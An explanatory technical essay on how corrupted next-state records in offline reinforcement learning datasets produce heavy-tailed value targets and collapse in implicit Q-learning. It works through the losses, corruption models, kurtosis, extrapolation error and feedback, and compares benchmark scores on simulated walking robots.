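# Heavy-tailed value targets from corrupted transitions in offline reinforcement learning

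## Learning values from a fixed dataset, and four ways to corrupt it

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without further interaction with the environment. It suits settings such as robotics, driving and healthcare, where trial and error by an untrained program would be expensive or dangerous and logs of earlier behaviour already exist. Those logs contain errors. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted one part of the records at a time and trained a range of offline methods on the results. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the most robust of the existing value-learning methods they compared, performed fairly well on a simulated hopping robot when states, actions or rewards were wrong, but failed almost completely when the recorded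 next state was wrong. They attribute this failure to heavy-tailed training targets, in which most values are ordinary but a few are extreme and distort the value estimates.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, the state is a list of 11 numbers (height, joint angles, velocities), the action is three motor torques, and faster forward movement earns more reward.

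A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is a policy with a high expected return, the sum of all future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Yang and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 percent. Two functions describe how good a situation is under a policy:

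$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

$V$ is the expected return from state $s$. $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy.

A dataset contains no values. It contains transitions, each one a recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$: state, action, reward, next state. The equation for $Q$ suggests a way to learn from them. Put the single recorded next state in place of the average over possible next states, and put the learner's current estimate of $V$ in place of the true one. The result is the target,

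$$r+\gamma V(s'),$$

and training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The difference between the target and the current $Q(s,a)$ is the TD error (TD for "temporal difference"). Building targets out of the learner's own current estimates goes by the name of bootstrapping. It lets information about a distant reward travel backwards through the states that lead to it, one step per update, and errors in $V$ travel by the same route.

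Most of a target is usually bootstrapped. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 3 at every step forever. At $\gamma=0.99$ the value of its state is $3/(1-0.99)=300$, and the target is $3+0.99\times 300=300$. The recorded reward makes up 1 percent of the target, and the other 99 percent is a neural network's discounted value estimate for whatever next state the record contains.

### The three losses of implicit Q-learning

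Ordinary Q-learning uses the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where the maximum is over all actions available in the next state. In an offline dataset, most of those actions never occur at that state, so the network must extrapolate their values. The maximum favours overestimated values, and the agent collects no new data that could correct them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which is designed to avoid this problem by never evaluating actions outside the dataset. IQL trains three functions, each with its own loss averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

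The loss for $Q$ is ordinary squared-error regression onto the target:

$$L_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V_\psi(s')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the two networks. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so with enough data $Q(s,a)$ settles at the reward plus the discounted average value of the states that can follow. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted an average here because a loss that favoured high targets would credit an action for one lucky transition into a good state, rather than for how it turns out overall. However, a single extreme target can move a mean arbitrarily far.

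$V$ should be higher than an average, because it ought to reflect the better actions available in a state and not the typical one. IQL gets this from expectile regression, a lopsided version of squared error:

$$L_V(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\psi(s)\big)\Big],\qquad L_2^\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so an action whose $Q$ lies above the current $V$ gets weight $\tau$, and one whose $Q$ lies below gets $1-\tau$. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, $V$ settles at the mean, 5, when $\tau=0.5$, because the loss is then symmetric. It settles at 7 when $\tau=0.7$ and at 9 when $\tau=0.9$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action the dataset contains for that state.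 This provides the maximum used in Q-learning without querying an unseen action. They use $\tau=0.7$ for simulated walking robots and 0.9 for harder maze tasks.

The $Q$ in this loss is a slowly updated copy of the trained network, which stabilizes training because $Q$ and $V$ are each learned from the other. IQL also trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their outputs, a technique called clipped double Q-learning.

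The last loss produces the policy, by imitation:

$$L_\pi(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\psi(s))\big)\,\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The IQL paper omits the minus sign and maximises this quantity. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the form here, which makes all three losses quantities to minimise. Without the exponential factor, this loss would be behaviour cloning, which imitates everything in the dataset. The factor gives more weight to recorded actions with a higher advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of its state. At $\beta=3$, the setting for walking robots, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about twenty times the weight of one with an advantage of −0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100.

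Neither value loss includes the policy. Errors in $Q$ and $V$ can therefore only change which recorded actions the policy imitates most. In methods that search for the action with the highest $Q$, such errors can push the agent towards actions far from any recorded ones.

### Four corruptions

Yang and colleagues set the amount of corruption with the corruption rate $c$, which is the share of transitions they alter, and the corruption scale $\epsilon$, which is the size of the alteration. From a dataset of $N$ transitions, they pick $cN$ at random and change one element in each. In the formulas below, states have $d_s$ dimensions, actions have $d_a$, and $\mathrm{std}(\cdot)$ is the standard deviation of each dimension over the whole dataset.

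| Corrupted element | Random corruption | Where the element enters IQL |
|---|---|---|
| State | $\hat s=s+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{std}(s)$, with $\lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^{d_s}$ | All three losses |
| Action | $\hat a=a+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{std}(a)$, with $\lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^{d_a}$ | All three losses |
| Reward | $\hat r\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-30\epsilon,30\epsilon]$ | Only the target in $L_Q$ |
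| Next state ("dynamics") | $\hat s'=s'+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{std}(s')$, with $\lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^{d_s}$ | Only the target in $L_Q$, through $V(s')$ |

The main experiments use $c=0.3$ and $\epsilon=1$, which are also the defaults in the code that Yang and colleagues released. At that scale no coordinate of a state moves by more than one standard deviation, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is 0.58. Because the noise is added to every coordinate independently, the typical total displacement in Hopper's 11 dimensions is about 1.9 standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to how the robot's joints move together. The altered state can therefore be a posture the robot never takes, even if each coordinate has an ordinary value.

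In reward corruption, unlike the other kinds, the random number replaces the true value instead of being added to it. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 after noticing that small random errors in rewards have little effect on offline methods. Altering the next state is called dynamics corruption because it falsifies the record of how the environment responds to an action. Each alteration changes only one stored record, so corrupting $s'$ leaves the state $s$ of the following record intact.

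Each of the four corruptions also has an adversarial version. In three of them, the alteration is chosen, within the same bounds, to lower the value estimate of an agent pretrained on clean data. The adversarial reward corruption instead multiplies the reward by $-\epsilon$.

Corrupted states and actions spoil the networks' inputs and the state-action pairs that the policy imitates, while corrupted rewards and next states leave both intact (see the right-hand column of the table). Behaviour cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so its scores in the experiments of Yang and colleagues are identical under those two corruptions (19.5 on Hopper in both cases). Reward corruption is the natural comparison for dynamics corruption because both affect IQL only through the target. If one does far more harm than the other, the reason must be how each changes the target. A corrupted reward at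 $\epsilon=1$ stays between −30 and 30 by construction, whereas the formula for a corrupted next state limits how far $s'$ moves but not how far $V(s')$ moves with it.

Outside experiments, such errors can come from sensors that drift, drop readings or add noise. Yang and colleagues also point to faults in storing, writing, reading, transmitting or processing the data, corrupted memory after loading, and deliberate changes by an intruder. Annotators who collect training data for robot control models may also introduce incorrect trajectories, by accident or on purpose, as He and colleagues note. Independent uniform noise is a simplified model of all these errors. A sensor stuck at one reading for an hour would leave a very different pattern, so results under uniform noise may not apply to it.

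The set-up has nevertheless become a common benchmark. For example, He and colleagues reuse the four random corruption formulas for agents that start offline and then continue learning from new interaction, with corruption in both phases. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also test under random and adversarial corruption. Their baselines are IQL and RIQL, the robust variant of IQL that Yang and colleagues built.

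### Clean tests and the normalised score

The data come from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, each paired with a simulator for testing. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) explain in *D4RL* that the simulator is necessary because a new policy may take actions that nobody recorded, and methods for estimating its performance from the old data alone were not yet reliable enough. Most of the corruption experiments use the "medium-replay" datasets. To make one, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online and kept every transition it gathered until its performance reached a middling level. The dataset therefore includes both the agent's poor early behavior and its more competent later behavior. Yang and colleagues prefer it because it is closer to real data than data collected by one finished policy.

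Only the training data are corrupted. Yang and colleagues test each trained agent in a clean environment, where the simulator returns true states and executes the agent's actions unaltered. They run 10 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and average the results over four random seeds. A poor result therefore reflects what the agent learned from corrupted data, not trouble handling corrupted observations at test time. Other work on robustness trains agents on clean data and adds disturbances during testing.

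Raw returns differ widely between robots, so papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy}-\text{return of a random policy}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. An agent worse than random scores below 0, and one better than the reference expert scores above 100. The returns in the formula are undiscounted, although training maximises a discounted sum. On the clean medium-replay data for Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues report 94.7 for IQL and 18.1 for behaviour cloning, which gives an idea of how much the learned values add. All datasets for one environment share the same two reference returns, so their scores are comparable. The measure is still standard, and *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example,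 reports results on it.

The score measures behaviour, though, and is only weak evidence about the values behind it. If every $Q$ and every $V$ were too high by the same amount, the advantages would not change and neither would the policy. Checking whether corruption distorts the targets therefore requires a statistic computed on the targets themselves.

### Heavy tails and kurtosis

For the purposes of this literature, a distribution is heavy-tailed if it has extreme values much more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. A normal distribution produces a value more than four standard deviations from its mean about once in 16,000 draws, so several such values in a sample of two thousand would be a clear sign of a heavy tail. Probability theory has stricter definitions, which require the tail to shrink more slowly than any exponential curve or, for some authors, the variance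 to be infinite. No finite sample can establish whether a distribution meets these definitions, so experimental papers report kurtosis instead.

Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. For $N$ numbers $X_1,\dots,X_N$ with mean $\bar X$ it is

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-\bar X)^2\Big)^2}.$$

Outliers can dominate kurtosis because it averages the fourth powers of standardized deviations. A number one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum being averaged, while a number ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a uniform distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8.

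The kurtosis formula printed by Yang and colleagues misplaces the square in the denominator. It squares each term before summing, $\sum_i\big((X_i-\bar X)^2/N\big)^2$, but the square belongs outside the sum. As printed, the fourth powers cancel and the formula gives $N$ for any data, which would be 2,048 for every sample they drew. The values they plot do differ between clean and corrupted datasets, so the error must be in the printed formula and not in the calculation. Comparing values across papers also requires care, because He and colleagues define kurtosis correctly but note that their software returns excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution comes out at 0.

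Mixing a few disturbed numbers into many undisturbed ones raises kurtosis even when the disturbance is bounded, so high kurtosis alone does not prove that any value has become extremely large. In the simplest case, where the clean numbers are all equal and a share $c$ of them receives uniform noise, the kurtosis is $1.8/c$. At a corruption rate of 0.3 this is 6, twice the normal distribution's value, however large the noise. For the kurtosis to go well above 6 with the same clean numbers and corruption rate, a few of the alterations must be amplified far more than the rest. Uniform noise in a reward enters the target unchanged, but uniform noise in a next state first passes through $V$, which can amplify it unevenly.

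## How a wrong next state becomes a large and lasting value error

Corrupting a transition changes either its target or the input paired with that target. The clean target of a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$. In the table below, a hat marks the corrupted element.

| Corrupted element | Target after corruption | Estimate trained towards it | Shift in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\hat r+\gamma V(s')$ | $Q(s,a)$ | $\hat r-r$ |
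| Action | $r+\gamma V(s')$ | $Q(s,\hat a)$ | None |
| State | $r+\gamma V(s')$ | $Q(\hat s,a)$ | None |
| Next state | $r+\gamma V(\hat s')$ | $Q(s,a)$ | $\gamma\,[V(\hat s')-V(s')]$ |

When an action $a$ is corrupted to $\hat a$, $Q(s,\hat a)$ is trained on the outcome of $a$. The target is still a plausible value, and the error is the true difference in value between taking $a$ and taking $\hat a$ once before continuing with the policy. In a long-horizon task, this difference is often a small part of the total value. A corrupted state has much the same effect. IQL also trains $V$ at $\hat s$, so even a posture that the robot never takes gets a value from a real outcome.

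A wrong reward shifts the target by exactly the reward error. The random reward corruption of Yang and colleagues is also milder than its size suggests. The replacement rewards average zero and do not depend on the state or action, so the expected recorded reward is $(1-c)\,r$. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies every value in IQL by the same constant, so with unlimited data and $c=0.3$, all values would shrink to 70 percent of their proper size and the ranking of actions would not change. With limited data, the noise around this average still does harm.

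The shift from a wrong next state depends on the network. Let $V^*$ be the value function that IQL would learn from unlimited clean data, and let $e(s)=V(s)-V^*(s)$ be the network's current error. Then

$$\gamma\,[V(\hat s')-V(s')]=\gamma\,[V^*(\hat s')-V^*(s')]+\gamma\,[e(\hat s')-e(s')].$$

The first term on the right is the true discounted difference in value between the two states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, every true value lies between 0 and 100, so this term is at most 99, which is already much larger than a typical reward. The second term comes from the network's errors and is limited only by what the network can output at $\hat s'$.

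Theory covers the first term better than the second. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much return IQL loses to corruption. They measure each corrupted reward or next state by $\zeta_i$, the largest change it can make to a target, but they consider only value functions whose outputs stay between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This assumption rules out extreme network outputs from the start. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the bound is

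$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $\zeta$ adds up the corruption over all $N$ records (each $\zeta_i$ counts twice) and $M\ge 1$ measures how well the data cover the policy. The returns of two policies can differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is below that trivial limit only if $\zeta/N$ is under 0.000025. The random reward corruption in the main experiments gives a $\zeta/N$ of about 9. The theorem shows how the loss shrinks as corruption becomes rare, but it has no force at the levels in the experiments.

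Maity and Mitra (2026) compare reward and next-state corruption more directly in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, which studies Q-learning with a table of values instead of a network. With probability $\varepsilon$, an adversary replaces the observed reward with any number, or the observed next state with any other state. For their robust version of the algorithm, the error that remains even with unlimited data is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$ for corrupted rewards and to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for corrupted next states. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, these expressions are 10 and 100. The comparison ignores constants, and only the reward term has a matching lower bound, so next-state corruption may be less harmful than its term suggests. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes sense, since a state's value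 can be that many times the largest reward.

Maity and Mitra prove that, even in this analysis, every table entry stays within a range proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. A wrong next state in their table is still one of the listed states, and the learner visits all of them. A neural network, however, also returns values for states that appear nowhere in its training data.

### Values at states outside the data

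IQL fits $V$ only at the recorded states $s$, because its loss for $V$ is an average over recorded pairs $(s,a)$, but its loss for $Q$ evaluates $V$ at the next state $s'$. This causes little trouble in an intact trajectory, where the next state of one record is the state of the following record. If corruption replaces $s'$ with $\hat s'$, usually no record starts from $\hat s'$, so no loss term fits $V(\hat s')$ to the data. IQL still avoids unseen actions, as Kostrikov and colleagues intended, but its design does not prevent it from evaluating unseen next states.

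Extrapolation error is a network's error on inputs unlike its training data. The term comes from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), which uses it for unseen state-action pairs and warns that an estimate may be "arbitrarily bad" if there is too little data near the input. In one of the paper's experiments, two agents with the same algorithm learned to control Hopper from the same growing dataset. One agent collected the data and the other only learned from them. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first remained stable. Unlike the first agent, it could not try an action it had overvalued and discover the mistake.

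Most offline methods since then have concentrated on unseen actions. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) is an exception. It treats unseen states as a separate problem and adds a penalty that lowers their values, and it outperformed methods that considered only unseen actions. For a corrupted record, however, the lowered value would still be wrong and would pull the targets down.

A network can fit all its data and still be far off at a corrupted state. Suppose that two coordinates of the state are always equal in the data, $x_1=x_2$, as when two joints move together, and that the correct value is $x_1$. The formula $51x_1-50x_2$ fits every record perfectly. If noise turns a next state of $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$, the formula returns 51 instead of 1. Training usually starts from small weights and may never reach such a solution, but the data do not rule it out. Independent noise on every coordinate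 moves states in directions that the data do not constrain. In the adversarial version of dynamics corruption, Yang and colleagues search for harmful directions, using 100 gradient steps for each altered state.

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how Q-networks behave away from their training data. They mainly used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step at one input also moves the output at another. This effect grew with distance in a two-layer network with ReLU units, the standard kind that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, although one would expect it to fade. A training step at (0.1, 0.2) moved the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as far as the output at (0.1, 0.2). Far from the origin, a ReLU network is approximately linear, so small changes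 in slope become large changes in output.

The value networks in the corruption experiments are also ReLU networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units. But the corrupted states there are much closer to the data than (4, 4) is in this example. On standardised states, noise at $\epsilon=1$ increases a state's typical distance from the centre of the data by only about 15 percent. The factor of 4.5 shows what can happen far from the data and is not an estimate for Hopper.

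In another experiment, closer to the present case, Yue and colleagues kept a random 1, 10 or 50 percent of the transitions in D4RL datasets for walking robots. At 1 percent, the record that follows a given transition has only a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so $V$ or $Q$ is almost never trained at the exact next state. All the methods they tested, including IQL, then showed diverging values, and their scores fell to about 50–150 points in total over nine tasks. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and limits how much training changes its output at distant inputs, raised the total for conservative Q-learning from 50 to 300. It made little difference on the full datasets. These results support the view that untrained next states can make values diverge and that the network's extrapolation is part of the reason, although small datasets are also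 harder to learn from anyway. The failures are more striking because no records were corrupted, so every next state was genuine.

### Ten targets under squared loss

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $\gamma=0.99$, and that ten transitions are so similar that the network gives them all the same $Q$. Each has a reward of 1 and a next state worth 100, so each target is $1+0.99\times100=100$. Now corrupt one of the ten. Under squared loss, the fit is the mean of the ten targets:

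| Corruption in one of ten transitions | Its target | Least-squares fit for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Reward becomes −30 | 69 | 96.9 |
| Next state becomes one truly worth 0 | 1 | 90.1 |
| Network values the next state at −100 | −98 | 80.2 |
| Network values the next state at −1,000 | −989 | −8.9 |

The lowest reward that the random corruption allows at $\epsilon=1$ is −30, which moves the fit by 3.1. Replacing a good next state with the worst possible one moves it by 9.9, even if the network makes no error. The last two rows require extrapolation error, because no state's true value can be below 0 when all rewards are at least 0. In the last row, a single wrong record among nine correct ones pulls the fitted value of an excellent action below 0.

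The gradient shows why. For a single estimate $q$ and targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$\frac{d}{dq}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-q)^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-q).$$

Each sample pulls $q$ towards its own target with a force of $2(y_i-q)$. When $q=100$, the nine clean samples exert no force, while the sample at −98 pulls downwards with a force of 396. As $q$ falls, the clean samples begin to pull it back up. The forces balance at $q=80.2$, where each clean sample has an error of 19.8 and the corrupted one has an error of −178.2, nine times as large in magnitude. Moving one target by $\Delta$ moves the fit by $\Delta/n$ for any $\Delta$, so adding data reduces the influence of one sample but does not put a bound on it.

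In a network, the gradient of one squared error is $-2\,(y-Q_\theta(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$, which scales with the error. Because the parameters $\theta$ are shared, a large error at one transition also changes $Q$ elsewhere. At a corruption rate of 0.3, a training batch of 256 transitions contains about 77 corrupted next states, and the few with the largest errors can dominate the average gradient.

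Yang and colleagues train with the Adam optimiser, which reduces this effect somewhat by dividing each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradients. An error a hundred times larger therefore does not cause a step a hundred times larger. It can still determine the direction of the step, and because it raises the typical gradient size, ordinary samples produce smaller steps for a while afterwards.

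The example can understate the error because, in a continuous state space, an exact pair $(s,a)$ rarely occurs twice, and a corrupted target may have few close neighbours to offset it. Its effect on $Q(s,a)$ then depends on how much the network smooths over nearby records. A network flexible enough to fit each record separately would reproduce the corrupted target almost exactly.

### How the error spreads and why it lasts

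An error in $Q(s,a)$ passes into $V(s)$ through the expectile loss, which gives more weight to Q-values above $V(s)$ than to those below it when $\tau>0.5$. Suppose a state has two equally common actions, both truly worth 100, and $\tau=0.7$. If one of the two estimates falls to 80, $V(s)$ drops by 6 to 94. If it rises to 120 instead, $V(s)$ rises by 14 to 114. Using the smaller of two Q-functions, as IQL does, pushes $V(s)$ downwards.

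The error in $V(s)$ then enters the targets of earlier transitions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an overestimate selected by the maximum in Q-learning "bootstraps backward and contaminates other estimates". Corrupted dynamics can have this effect without a maximum, because the recorded next state is already one with an unreliable value. If the error passes through each state undiluted, it shrinks only by the discount factor at each step, as distant rewards do.

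Many small errors can add up to more than one large one. For a finite MDP and a fixed policy, Fujimoto and colleagues derive an exact equation for the gap $\epsilon_{\mathcal D}$ between the true value and the value learned from a dataset. In the notation used here, with a reward that depends only on $s$ and $a$, it is

$$\epsilon_{\mathcal D}(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-P_{\mathcal D}(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_{\mathcal D}(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\epsilon_{\mathcal D}(s').$$

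$P_{\mathcal D}$ is the frequency of each next state in the data, $V_{\mathcal D}$ is the learned value function, and $\epsilon_{\mathcal D}(s')$ is the average gap over the policy's actions in $s'$. The first sum is the error at this step, and the second adds the errors from later states. Fujimoto and colleagues were considering datasets too small to show the true frequencies, but corrupting next states changes $P_{\mathcal D}$ directly. Suppose 30 percent of next states are wrong and the learned values at the wrong ones are on average 1 point too low. The error at each step is then $0.99\times0.3\times1=0.297$. If every state has this error, the total is $0.297/(1-0.99)=29.7$ points.

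When trained on corrupted data, several methods first improve and then collapse. Yang and colleagues suspect a similar cause, that repeated target updates accumulate errors along the trajectory, but they did not test this separately.

More training does not remove the error. Yang and colleagues train for 3 million steps with 256 transitions each, or 768 million draws from a fixed dataset, so training reuses each corrupted record many times with the same wrong next state. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that offline learning lacks the self-correction of online learning, but for corrupted next states even new data might not help directly, because if $\hat s'$ is a posture that the robot cannot take, exploration will never produce a record that starts there.

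The error affects the policy through the weight $\exp(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$, which is capped at 100. An action with a true advantage of 0 should have a weight of 1. At $\beta=3$, overestimating its advantage by 1.54 raises the weight to the cap, and underestimating it by 2 lowers the weight to 0.0025, which practically removes the record from the imitation loss. Larger errors in either direction hardly change this record's weight further. A target that is wrong by 1,000 is therefore worse for the policy than one that is wrong by 10 mainly because it also disturbs many other estimates by different amounts, and so changes which actions appear better than their alternatives.

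He and colleagues measured this last link and found that heavy-tailed $Q$ targets also made the learned policy more heavy-tailed. The same weighting had no such effect on clean data. They expect the policy's heavier tails to do little harm when the agent always executes its most probable action, as it does in offline tests. The tails matter more when the agent goes on to explore online, because a heavy-tailed policy tries extreme actions too often.

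### A one-number model of feedback

So far we have treated the wrong value at $\hat s'$ as fixed. In practice it comes from the network being trained, so it can grow along with the estimates it distorts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists three ingredients, together known as the deadly triad, that can make value learning unstable when combined: function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping, and data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. In the worst case, higher estimates raise the targets, which raise the estimates again, without end. Offline value learning with a network has all three ingredients even when the data is clean.

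The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that every state has the same value $v$ and every reward is $r$. A share $p$ of the recorded next states are corrupted, and for these the network returns $m$ times the proper value. Each round of updates then replaces $v$ with

$$r+\gamma\,\big[(1-p)\,v+p\,m\,v\big]=r+g\,v,\qquad g=\gamma\,(1-p+pm).$$

If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, $v$ settles at $r/(1-g)$. If $g$ exceeds 1, each round multiplies the existing estimate by more than 1, and a positive estimate grows without limit. The threshold is

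$$m>1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma p}.$$

For $p=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 1.034. If the network overvalues corrupted next states by just 3.4 percent, consistently, the estimates never settle. With $r=1$ the model gives these results:

| $m$ | Long-run value (correct: 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.02 | 246 |
| 1.03 | 917 |
| 1.05 | No limit; growth approaches a doubling every 143 rounds |

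The margin is this narrow because only discounting keeps bootstrapped values finite, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it removes just 1 percent per step. At $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold would be 1.37. With $\gamma=0.99$ and only 10 percent of next states corrupted, it would be 1.10. Undervaluation does not cause runaway growth unless $m$ is strongly negative, but consistently undervaluing the corrupted next states by 10 percent still removes three quarters of the value. Above the threshold, estimates can also fall without limit, as happens at $m=1.05$ to any estimate that starts below about −206.

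Yue and colleagues describe the same kind of feedback in real networks and call it self-excitation. In their simplest case, the target for a single training input $x$ depends on the network's output at another input, $x^*$. Raising the output at $x$ by 1 also raises the output at $x^*$ by an amount given by the neural tangent kernel. If $\gamma$ times this amount exceeds 1, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and the error grows with every step. More concretely, then, $m$ is how far the value at a corrupted next state moves when ordinary values move by 1.

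For many inputs, Yue and colleagues replace the ratio with a matrix and look at its largest eigenvalue. In tests on D4RL data, training diverged when this eigenvalue was positive, and larger discount factors increased it. In another test, all rewards were 0, so every correct value was 0, but the estimates still exploded. They used the values from steps 450 to 500 to predict that the network would break down at step 605, and it did.

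These results are for Q-learning with clean next states, where the maximum over actions leads the learner to unfamiliar inputs. The theory requires those inputs to eventually stop changing, and corrupted next states in IQL meet this requirement because they never change. But the theory does not carry over directly, because it describes one network, while the loop in IQL runs through two, $Q$ and $V$, with different losses.

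The one-number model leaves out slow-moving target networks. IQL trains $V$ on a copy of $Q$ that moves 0.5 percent of the way towards the current $Q$ at each step. In the model, this slow copy would delay growth without changing the threshold. At $m=1.05$ the doubling time becomes about 29,000 steps, which is still short compared with 3 million. The slow copy seems to help real networks more than it helps the model. Yue and colleagues left it out of their theory, but in a separate test on reduced datasets it helped to prevent divergence. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove that several unstable algorithms converge once they use a target network. Their proofs cover linear value functions and require a penalty on large weights and a modified update rule that keeps the parameters within limits.

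The model also ignores generalisation between states and treats $m$ as a constant. Generalisation can increase the error, as in self-excitation, or reduce it if $\hat s'$ lies close to recorded states that keep its value low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) reports many runs of online deep Q-learning in which all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. In many runs the estimates quickly rose to unrealistic levels but then came back down, and none grew without bound. Those agents could correct themselves with new data, which an offline learner cannot do. Still, a long period of badly inflated values may be more common than unlimited growth.

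Errors at corrupted next states have mixed signs, and in the model $m$ affects $v$ only through its average. If half of the corrupted next states have $m=1.5$ and the other half $m=0.5$, the average is 1 and $v$ stays at 100, although 30 percent of the targets are wrong by about 50. Heavy tails and runaway growth are therefore separate problems. A few extreme errors that cancel on average produce heavy-tailed targets around a correct mean. If instead every corrupted next state has $m=1.05$, the mean grows without limit, but the targets take only two values at any moment. Their kurtosis is about 1.8, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

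## What experiments show about the damage and its cause

Yang and colleagues ran their main benchmark on medium-replay data for the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The table gives mean normalised scores over the three robots at a corruption rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions missing from the data. EDAC trains many Q-functions and uses their lowest output.

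| Method | Corruption | Actions | Rewards | States | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Random | 63.3 | 59.1 | 33.5 | 18.6 |
| IQL | Adversarial | 31.0 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 9.3 |
| CQL | Random | 50.8 | 57.6 | 23.7 | 9.9 |
| CQL | Adversarial | 19.0 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 1.0 |
| EDAC | Random | 77.1 | 15.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| EDAC | Adversarial | 33.4 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | Random | 25.7 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
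| Behaviour cloning | Adversarial | 11.6 | 23.8 | 22.9 | 23.8 |

IQL, CQL and EDAC all score lowest when the next states are corrupted. All three then score below behaviour cloning, which only imitates the data. Their learned values should improve on imitation but made the policies worse.

IQL averages 18.6 under random next-state corruption, with scores of 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper. With corrupted rewards, it scores 42.3, 65.3 and 69.7 on the same tasks. Some of these scores vary a lot between seeds (the standard deviation for corrupted rewards on Hopper is 18.8), so the small difference between corrupting actions and corrupting rewards may be chance. The 68-point gap on Hopper between corrupting next states and corrupting rewards is too large to be explained by chance.

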